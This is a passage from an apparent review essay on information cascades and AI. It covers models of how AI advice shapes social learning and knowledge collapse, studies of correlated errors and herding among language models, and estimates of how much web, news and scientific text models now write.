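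Below the threshold, the queue is more accurate than the AI alone. Whether it is also more accurate than a queue with no AI depends on how people break ties. With an AI of precision 0.75, the wrong-cascade rate is 0.187. Without an AI, the rate is 0.155 if tied people follow their own signals and 0.247 if they toss a coin.

These results assume that observers know how many people use the AI and how good it is, and that they reason perfectly from this information. The echo-discount effect disappears if people count endorsements naively, because Carol would then read two endorsements as two independent signals even if half the queue used the same chatbot. Wang also assumes that AI users have no evidence of their own, although real users can check an answer against what they know. There is only one AI, and its signal stays fixed, so it never learns from the choices it has influenced.

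### When the AI learns from its users

The averaging model of Acemoglu and colleagues has the feedback that Wang leaves out. People hold a numerical estimate of something, such as next year's inflation, and revise it in rounds. Three quantities describe the AI's part:

- The training weights α set how much each person's belief counts in the AI's training data. They add up to one.
- Reliance β is the weight a person puts on the AI's output when revising their own belief.
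- Persistence ρ is the weight the AI's new output puts on its previous output. A low ρ means an AI that updates fast.

In each round,

AI's new output = ρ × (its last output) + (1−ρ) × (average belief, weighted by α)

person's new belief = (1−β) × (average belief of the people they listen to) + β × (AI's last output).

The learning gap is the distance between the eventual consensus and the plain average of the original signals, which is the best estimate anyone could make from them.

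Two people are enough to see the effect. They trust each other as much as themselves, so without an AI they would settle on the average of their two signals, and the learning gap would be zero. Now add an AI that trains only on the first person, so that α = (1, 0), with β = 0.2 for both people and ρ = 0.5. After one exchange both people hold the average, while the AI's first output is simply the first person's original estimate. From then on the AI pulls the two people towards that estimate and they pull it back. The AI's first output ends up with a weight of

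β / (β + 1 − ρ) = 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29

in the final consensus, and the average gets the remaining 0.71. The first person has all of the 0.29 and half of the 0.71, so their weight rises from 0.50 to 0.64. If the first person's estimate was 100 and the second's was 200, they settle on about 136 instead of 150. Neither of them has learned anything new, and neither trusts the first person any more than before.

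As shown earlier, training weights can improve learning reliably only if the AI updates slowly enough. But slow updating doesn't make up for bad training weights, and in the two-person example it makes the outcome worse. Slowing the updates by raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the first person's weight from 0.64 to 0.83, because the AI's lopsided first output persists for longer.

In the two-person case, an AI can only make the estimate worse, because the two people would have reached the best estimate without it. An AI can help when a group has more influence than its size justifies. Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Without an AI, the majority's signals get 78 percent of the weight in the consensus, although the majority is 67 percent of the population. The majority's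 weight approaches 80 percent as the groups become completely separate. An AI that gives the majority more than 80 percent of its training weight always makes the consensus worse, and the harm grows as the groups become more separate.

Giving the minority extra weight in training doesn't reliably fix this. When people rely only a little on the AI, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately segregated. If the groups mix freely, the AI overcorrects because there is little to correct. If they hardly mix at all, the minority's views circulate through the AI with too little from the majority to balance them.

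Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. In their model, two groups each have first-hand evidence about a different topic. When each local AI trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does, learning improves on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing the local AIs with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global AI has to use the same training weights for both topics, while each topic requires more weight on the group that knows it.

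The advantage of local AIs depends partly on how the model represents people who know nothing about a topic. These people start from a belief of zero and pass it on as though it were information, so an AI that leaves them out is bound to look good. The gap between local and global AIs would be smaller if these people stayed silent, or if a global AI could tell who knew what. A real developer could also weight sources differently for medicine than for sport.

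People in this model never realize that the AI is repeating their own views. They have the persuasion bias that DeMarzo and colleagues described, whereas everyone in Wang's queue is a perfect Bayesian. Averaging limits the damage because the consensus always lies between the lowest and highest original signals, and a small change in the signals changes it only a little, unlike in a queue with yes-or-no choices.

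### Why people might stop looking for themselves

Both models take people's evidence as given, but an AI can also change how much evidence people collect. Suppose an AI is right 75 percent of the time, and an hour of research would give someone a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who has only a yes-or-no decision to make gains nothing from the research, because the AI is the better bet even when the two disagree. Yet if a hundred people all reason this way, they share a 25 percent chance of being wrong, while the majority of a hundred independent signals would almost never be wrong. This is Banerjee's herd externality at an earlier stage, because these people never acquire a signal, whereas his second customer had one and withheld it.

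Peterson simulates a version of this problem in which public knowledge loses breadth. In the simulation, knowledge is a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample that covers only the middle, or do nothing. The hundred most recent samples make up public knowledge, and people earn more the closer their sample moves public knowledge to the truth. Rare ideas therefore become more valuable as they become scarcer, which gives people a reason to seek them out.

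That incentive is too weak under Peterson's default settings. He measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance is 0.09 with no discount on AI samples, 0.22 with a 20 percent discount, and 0.40 with a 50 percent discount. The damage is smaller when people learn the value of rare ideas faster or when the AI covers more of the distribution. The effect is minimal if the AI leaves out only what lies more than two standard deviations from the middle, compared with 0.75 in the default.

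The losses build up only because Peterson assumes that every ten rounds, a new generation takes existing public knowledge to be all there is and searches within it. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses some of its tails but then stays stable. Peterson justifies the assumption with cascade reasoning: if earlier people would have looked into anything worthwhile, then the absence of an idea suggests it wasn't worth much. This inference is mistaken when the idea is absent because nobody looked into it.

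The simulation takes the narrowness of the AI's samples as an input, so it can't show that real models are narrow. It also concerns variety more than truth. A belief that becomes rare and disappears may be false, in which case losing it does no harm.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice affects people's effort to learn. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's condition. Studying a case produces both. The person who studies it benefits from the specific knowledge, while the general knowledge goes into a shared stock that nobody has a private reason to contribute to. An AI that gives good specific advice makes studying less worthwhile, so people study less and add less to the shared stock.

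The general stock also becomes outdated as the world changes. If X measures how precisely people know the general facts (the inverse of the variance of their estimate), E is what their effort adds in a period and D is how much the facts shift, the next period's stock is

1 / (1/(X + E) + D).

With D = 0.1 and X = 5, people must add another 5 each period to keep the stock of general knowledge at 5. If they add only 2.5, the stock falls to 4.3 in the next period. General knowledge also makes effort worthwhile, so a smaller stock leads to less effort, which shrinks the stock again.

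This spiral can reduce general knowledge to zero only if effort responds strongly enough to its reward. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², so half the stock needs only a quarter of the effort. The reward for effort falls more slowly, with the square root of X. If a 1 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by 2 percent, halving the stock halves people's effort, which is more than enough to maintain what is left. If the same fall cuts effort by 6 percent, halving the stock reduces effort to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking. The dividing line is a 4 percent cut, or an elasticity of 4. If the elasticity is lower, a better AI reduces general knowledge but can't eliminate it. If it is higher, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and if the AI's advice is accurate enough, every community does.

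An elasticity above 4 is a very strong response. It probably isn't typical of doctors or engineers, whose training and professional standards keep effort from falling very far, but it is easier to imagine among volunteers. The three economists cite two earlier findings of this kind. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people turned to AI. Lyu and colleagues found in 2025 that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

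Even without a collapse, the long-run benefits of AI in this model peak at some level of accuracy and decline beyond it. Better sharing of human knowledge always helps. If sharing is very good and effort is elastic enough for a collapse to be possible, the best level of accuracy is more than 80 percent of the level at which collapse becomes inevitable. A society looking for the best level by trial and error would therefore have little room to overshoot it before collapse became inevitable.

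The model's strongest assumption is that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. It also assumes that AI adds nothing to the stock of general knowledge. When the economists let AI generate some general knowledge, the stock no longer falls to zero, but human effort can still collapse if AI is an imperfect substitute for it. The model therefore applies better to subjects where only people who are there can find things out, such as local politics, than to mathematics.

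### Do different models make the same mistakes?

AI models that make the same mistakes act like one model, at least when they are wrong. The single shared signal in Wang's queue may therefore be realistic even though people can choose between many models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions that pairs of models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a harder set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

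Comparing models' shared errors with random picking is a weak test, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who don't know an answer also tend to choose the same wrong one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by comparing each pair of models with how often the other models in a group of 38 choose the same wrong option. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs whose writing was most alike in structure scored 0.17 and the least alike scored 0.09. Particular pairs therefore agree on wrong answers only slightly more than models do in general. For the public record, however, an error that nearly every model makes matters more than one that only two share.

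The same pattern holds for recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula Bara uses for correlated reports, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Two judges that are each right 92 percent of the time, with errors correlated at this level, are wrong in about 5 percent of the cases where they agree. If their errors were independent, that figure would be under 1 percent.

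Hard questions don't seem to explain the correlation, since it hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult weaker models found each question. It also didn't matter much whether the judges came from different companies. Six leading models together gave as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models with freely downloadable weights raised this to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often, and the majority of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

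Voting can be less accurate than using a single good model, because two models that share a mistake can outvote a third that is right. When Hossain and colleagues tested GPT, Claude and Grok on 300 pairs of responses from another dataset, the three were right 71 percent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these apparent failures may be mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading. If the result holds up, some errors can't be found by comparing models' answers, no matter how many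 models are compared.

Asking the same model again helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. On one set of questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. If the answers had been independent and unbiased, averaging a team's 30 answers would have cut the error by about three quarters. The typical team achieved about 2 percent of that reduction.

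*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is an exception. It reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while the errors of eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This is the opposite of the pattern Kim and colleagues found, since the best models' errors were the most independent. The amount of overlap depends on the task and on how researchers score it, so a correlation from one benchmark is a poor guide to the correlation on another.

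Shared errors affect the public record only if people adopt them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this is unavoidable, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro also found that, on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards what the models would have said, but no more than the actual outcomes would explain.

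This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it compared the last forecasts before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few forecasters could have been relying on ChatGPT for long. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Even before ChatGPT, the forecasters' errors followed much the same pattern across five subject areas as the models' errors. With only five areas, the similarity could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the models had learned the pattern from people. In that case, a model asked to check a common mistaken belief may repeat it.

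## Experiments on whether language models follow the crowd

Models can share a mistake without seeing each other's answers. But for a mistake to spread through a cascade, a model has to change its answer when it sees what others chose. Researchers have tested whether models do this using experiments designed for people. In the largest experiment, most models followed the crowd more than people did. In another, models hardly followed it at all, even when doing so would have been to their advantage.

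### The Music Lab, repeated with models

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the Music Lab, an online market where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided participants among nine separate "worlds". In one, nobody could see what others had downloaded. In the other eight, people saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so differences between these eight worlds had to come from chance and from how people reacted to the counts. In a second experiment, the most downloaded songs also appeared at the top of the list. Different songs became hits in different worlds, especially when popular songs came first.

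Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They used software to generate 48 new songs, so the models' training data was unlikely to include the songs or their reputation, and showed the models only titles and lyrics. Each participant was a fresh run of a model with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next participant's turn.

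Each model had one independent world of 1,440 participants, with no counts. It also had eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 participants each, with counts but songs in random order, and eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, with songs listed by count. The total across all models was 168,480 participants.

The study has two main measures. Divergence shows how far a world has moved from what the same model recommends when it sees no counts. If p(i) is a song's share of all recommendations in a world with counts and p₀(i) is its share in the independent world, divergence is

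Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / p₀(i) ), summed over all songs.

Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds of the same kind. Suppose there are only two songs, equally popular when nobody sees counts. If the first song gets 80 percent of recommendations in every world with counts, divergence is 0.19 but unpredictability is zero, because the counts distort the result in the same way each time. If the first song gets 80 percent in some worlds and 20 percent in others, divergence is still 0.19 in each, but unpredictability is above zero because the winner depends on chance.

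Seeing the counts changed what every model recommended. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, herded less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people.

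Unpredictability rose in every model too. Under strong influence, it averaged 0.024 per song across the 13 models. About 57 percent of the recommendations in one world would have to go to different songs to match another world with the same model, compared with about 7 percent for two random halves of the independent world. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were modestly more unpredictable than people on average, though three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

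The ninefold figure probably makes reasoning models look worse than they are. Divergence rises steeply when a world favours songs that hardly anyone recommended without seeing counts. There were more such songs for models than for people, because models' independent choices were concentrated on fewer songs. Correlations give a different result. The table shows how closely a song's share in the worlds with counts matched its share in the independent world, and how closely the first 30 participants' choices matched everyone else's.

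| | Match with independent choices, weak influence | Match with independent choices, strong influence | Match with first 30, weak influence | Match with first 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Reasoning models stayed as close to their independent choices as people did when influence was weak, and closer than people did when it was strong. Their choices closely matched those of the first 30 participants partly because copies of one model tend to like the same songs whether or not they see counts. Shared taste can't explain the match for Gemma 3 4B, whose later choices under strong influence had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 participants but only 0.118 with its own independent choices.

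### Why good songs did not recover

Human listeners gradually corrected early differences in popularity that had arisen by chance. Hashemi and colleagues split each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and found that the later downloads were closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation with independent taste rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The human listeners resemble participants in urn experiments who kept breaking cascades by acting on their own signals.

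The selection step may explain part of the difference. Before picking four songs, a model knows only their titles, so the counts are a sensible guide to which lyrics to read. But if every model uses them that way, a good song with an unlucky start goes unread, and no model forms a judgement that could correct its count. When participants could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Reducing the randomness in the models' answers did not reduce divergence. A search tool that passes only a few top-ranked pages to a model limits what it reads in a similar way.

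The comparison with people is loose. People heard the music and decided whether to download it, while models read lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. People also paid far more attention to the top of a list, so some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may be a habit of picking whatever comes first. And 720 participants may be too few to show a slow correction.

More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general ability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Models stronger than these 13 have since come out, and they should be harder to sway in this task if the trend holds.

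### A game in which models ignored the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) had four models play a trading game that Cipriani and Guarino had earlier run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or pass, and each has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Before seeing their signal, traders state what they would do if it were good and what they would do if it were bad. Anyone who would make the same trade in both cases is ignoring their own signal, as people in a cascade do.

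Hansen and Lee ran three versions, which differ in how the price responds to trades.

- In the first version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades revealed, so traders should always follow their own signals. The models made the same trade on either signal in 9 percent of decisions, compared with 19 percent for the professionals. In every one of these cases, the models were trading against the crowd.
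- In the second, the price moves too slowly, and following the crowd is sometimes the best choice. It would have been best in 37 percent of the models' decisions, but they never did it. The professionals made the same trade on either signal in 12 percent of decisions.
- In the third, the price never moves, which gives traders the same problem as people in the 1992 queue. Following the crowd would have been best in 38 percent of decisions, yet the models followed their own signals more than 99 percent of the time.

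The models avoided cascades because they left out useful evidence. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one session, sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, and one model's plan was to buy even after a bad signal, because 30 is more than 15.52. But that price already reflected two more sales than purchases, and adding a bad signal makes the asset worth only about 7.

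People in the urn experiments also gave their own signals too much weight, though much less than this. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in *Steering the Herd*, where models played the people in a queue. The models overreacted to private signals that contradicted the prevailing belief, so it took a stronger public belief to start a cascade.

As with people, the bias costs the traders money but would help anyone who learns from their trades. Hansen and Lee also told the models when following the crowd was optimal. With this guidance, the models in the second version of the game followed the crowd in 47 percent of decisions, although doing so was optimal in 82 percent, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency.

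### Why the two experiments disagree

A trader in the game has a signal of known accuracy and can turn it into a value with one line of arithmetic. Using the other traders' choices is harder, because the trader has to infer what each choice reveals. In the song experiment, a model knows almost nothing about an unread song except its count. One possible explanation for both results is that models rely on whichever evidence is easiest to use, which was the private signal in the game and the crowd in the song experiment.

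The models' reliance on private signals in the trading game appears fragile. In the original game, good signals were white and bad ones were blue. When Hansen and Lee made good signals red and bad ones green, reversing the usual associations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time. In some decisions, Llama 3 began to make the same trade whichever signal it received, often with the crowd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only one of the four models that the researchers ran with extended reasoning, behaved much as before.

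Of the two tasks, only the game has a correct answer. Each asset has a true value, so ignoring good evidence is a mistake. In the song experiment, the models were deciding what to recommend to others. A high count is some evidence of what others like, so a model that uses it may be answering well. Divergence in the song experiment therefore measures influence, not an error rate.

### How a group gets stuck

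De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly models respond to a majority when they have no other information. (This De Marzo is not the DeMarzo who described persuasion bias.) They put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave each copy one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At each step, one copy was given a list of the other copies' opinions, without any arguments or a record of its own previous choice, and chose which opinion to support. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social.

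Nearly all the results fit one curve. If m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, a model chooses the first opinion with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number h measures the model's own leaning, and β measures how strongly it responds to the group.

If the model has no leaning and the group is almost evenly split, β = 1 means that the model chooses each opinion about as often as the group holds it, as a sampler would. A higher β means that the model exaggerates small majorities, as a majority reader does. A group can stay stuck on the opinion that its members would otherwise reject only if β is above 1.

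With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a model picks its preferred opinion 69 percent of the time when the rest of the group is evenly split. But if nearly everyone starts on the other side, the formula predicts that about 94 percent of the group will stay there. At β = 2, the group switches to the preferred opinion if the leaning is strong enough that members would pick it more than about 74 percent of the time in an evenly split group.

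By this test, a group of Gemma 3 27B models could get stuck on the opinion the model disfavoured for more than 60 percent of opinion pairs. The share was about 60 percent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction by starting groups with 95 percent of members on the disfavoured side. The curve correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would recover.

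Temporary opposition can have a lasting effect on a group of models. For one pair of opinions, researchers added 35 copies of Gemma, fixed to the opposing opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma models. The group switched to that opinion and kept it after the 35 copies were removed. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 fixed opponents had no lasting effect, because the models' own bias was too strong.

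De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow majorities more closely, the opposite of what Hashemi and colleagues found. Reasoning may account for the difference. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or minimized it in models that offered it, while the most capable models in the song experiment could reason before answering. The opinion experiment also gave models only the list of opinions to reason about.

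### Systems that are Bayesian by design

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, apply cascade theory to a chain of language model agents. In each agent, a language model reads a text and reduces it to a simple observation, such as whether it contains hate speech. A separate program then combines that observation with earlier verdicts by Bayes' rule and publishes a new verdict. They prove that the chain always falls into an information cascade after a finite number of steps, even if each agent can also see the last few observations.

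In one example, agents judge whether a user spreads hate speech, and each observation is right 80 percent of the time. A cascade starts once the public belief falls below 0.2 or rises above 0.8. If the belief starts at 0.34, a single observation against the claim lowers it to 0.11 and ends further learning. In a run that started there, the agents settled on the wrong verdict.

These cascades occur because Jain and Krishnamurthy built their system with a perfect Bayesian program to weigh the verdicts. The result is a warning to engineers who build chains of models that pass on only their verdicts, but it doesn't show that an ordinary model would reason this way. Jain and Krishnamurthy also test ordinary models for a form of rational choice, but they test how a model classifies texts on its own, which can't show how it weighs other people's choices.

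The paper also describes how naive counting can arise even when every update follows Bayes' rule. If agents update a shared belief at different times, one of them can receive back a belief that already includes its own earlier observation.

### From taste to fact

The experiments on songs and opinions don't show how often models adopt false statements. On a factual question, a model's leaning comes from its training. For well-known facts, this leaning should be strong enough to resist most majorities, as it was for renewable energy. Obscure facts are more like the evenly balanced opinions, on which models followed the group.

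Some studies test conformity by showing models other people's answers to questions that have a correct answer. According to the review by Hashemi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that models conform more when they are unsure, when more peers agree and when the peers sound confident. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), which tested models on medical, legal and investment cases, also gives uncertainty a central role. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models herd towards the most confident peer even when a minority has better support. A peer's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right if the peer is another model repeating something it read.

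Qu and colleagues found in 2026 that wrong peers made models abandon correct answers more than correct peers made them fix wrong ones. A crowd that is correct about half the time could therefore make models less accurate than they would be alone.

None of the three ways of reading a record fits all these results. The opinion experiment fits a majority reader in the many cases where β is above 1. The song experiment can't distinguish a majority reader from a sampler, because the worlds would end differently with either. The traders fit none of the three, since they mostly ignored the record, whereas a Bayesian would have followed the crowd in over a third of their decisions with slow or fixed prices. Newer models can do much better when the problem is fully specified, as in the puzzles of Shao and colleagues.

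Reasoning seems to help most when a model can work out the answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested ways of making 23 models less conformist. On questions whose answers can be derived, reasoning made models better both at resisting wrong peers and at learning from correct ones. On hard science questions and short questions of fact, models that were better at resisting wrong peers tended to learn less from correct ones. A model can't derive a minor official's date of birth, for example, so if it doesn't know the date, it has little basis for doubting five pages that agree.

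## How much text models publish and how certain it sounds

Five pages that agree on a minor official's date of birth are weaker evidence if models wrote some of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of five million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to train models. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

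### Why the estimates differ

Estimates like this depend on a detector, a program that looks for patterns typical of model-written text. Detectors flag some human text by mistake and miss some model text. If a detector flags a share f of human pages and a share s of pages with model text, then

true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

For example, if f = 0.045, s = 0.72 and a detector flags 27 percent of pages, the corrected estimate is that 33 percent contain model text. Visokay and colleagues use a fuller version of this correction, with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when hardly any could contain model text. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages from that period. In tests, it caught about 72 percent of fully model-written text in English but only 36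 percent in other languages. Their estimate of 32.8 percent for English-only pages is therefore more reliable than their estimate of 17.0 percent for pages with no English.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used the same archive and detector but reported a much lower figure, 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Pew did not correct for the detector's errors, and it kept short pages that Visokay and colleagues left out. These two differences can't explain the whole gap. About 58 percent of archived pages had enough text for Visokay and colleagues to use. Even if none of the shorter pages contained model text, leaving them out would raise Pew's figure only to 17 percent, or to about 22 percent after a correction that assumes the detector catches 72 percent of model text. Pew also seems to have set the detector more strictly, since the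 detector flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. At that setting, it would have to miss about half of all model text to explain the rest of the gap. Until someone measures how much it misses, the plausible range for English pages is a tenth to a third.

These figures are lower because they include pages written before ChatGPT existed. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10 to 15 percent of all pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports 35 percent, for websites that were new in mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that 50 percent of new English-language articles are mostly AI-generated.

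| Study | What it counted | Share | Human text flagged by mistake | Who did or supported the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% | 4.5% of English-only pages (corrected for) | University researchers |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | About 1% | Pew's own staff |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% | None above 50 words, in a small test | University and Internet Archive researchers, with a grant from Pangram for use of its detector |
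| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | 1.4–1.8%, depending on the detector | Graphite, a marketing agency, with permission from three detector makers |

Both teams that arrived at 35 percent used detectors from one company, Pangram, so the two figures are not independent confirmation. Visokay and colleagues tested how often two Pangram detectors make the same errors. The commercial detector missed 36 percent of the texts that the open one had missed, but only 4 percent of those the open one had caught. They left the commercial detector out of their estimate because including it "would count the same evidence twice".

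Graphite also found that the model-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth. Both findings can be true. Even a steady share of new articles raises the model-written share of all pages as new pages accumulate. That alone wouldn't make the rise speed up, so model text has probably also been spreading in text Graphite doesn't measure, such as product pages and articles that a person drafted and a model edited. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautions that many articles are no longer purely human or purely model-written, and Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts that a person had reworked.

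Model text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected 90 percent of sites, and on 11.6 percent of pages from the few hundred most central ones. The share was 29.5 percent on .com addresses and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov. Only small sites may cover a local business or a new product, so model text could make up most of what a search finds on such subjects. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* reports that a detector flagged 42.7 percent of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as model text.

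### Newspapers, Wikipedia and scientific papers

American newspapers publish less model text than the web at large. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. False alarms can't explain much of this, because the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. Pangram staff co-wrote the paper, and the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy helped fund the work.

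Russell and colleagues then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged articles by hand. They found at least one made-up claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the flagged articles and 5 of the others. Small newspapers use AI most and may also have fewer editors, so AI may not explain the whole difference. Readers can't easily allow for the difference, because only seven authors in a sample of 200 flagged articles disclosed that they had used AI.

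Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text on new websites and the share of false claims there. This is weak evidence that model text is accurate, because fifty people each checked claims from only five articles, or fewer than eight articles for each of the 33 months. The study also found no significant fall in the number of links to outside sources.

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated that 4.36 percent of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024 had significant AI-generated content. They set two detectors to flag no more than 1 percent of articles from before March 2022. One flagged 156 of the 2,909 new articles and the other flagged 96, with 45 on both lists. The detectors' false positives among the older articles did not overlap, which makes the 45 fairly convincing. The flagged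 articles had fewer references than new articles in general.

Estimates for scientific papers vary most. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, conclude that 89 percent of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of a model's help by December 2025. They counted words instead of using a detector. For example, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts that month, compared with the 33 percent expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. Models must therefore have added it to at least 17 of every 67 abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so they helped write at least a quarter of all abstracts. Sets of several marker words give higher minimums, and the team uses the highest reliable one as its estimate.

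In simulations, this method came within two percentage points of the true share. But it assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed the old trend. If scientists have picked up words from models and now use them in their own writing, the estimate is too high.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a far lower figure, using a detector that classed 11.2 percent of medical publications as containing AI-generated text as of March 2025. For papers from 2024, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares earlier studies and estimates about 10 percent, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 52 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from light editing. A paper with one polished paragraph counts towards the 89 percent, but a detector may well miss that paragraph.

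None of these studies measures whether a text adds new evidence, which is what matters most for a cascade. A scientist who runs an experiment and has a model tidy up the report still adds a private signal to the record. In samples of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model use in 68 percent of passages from discussion sections and 32 percent of those from methods sections, where scientists describe what they did.

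### Why a model guesses instead of admitting doubt

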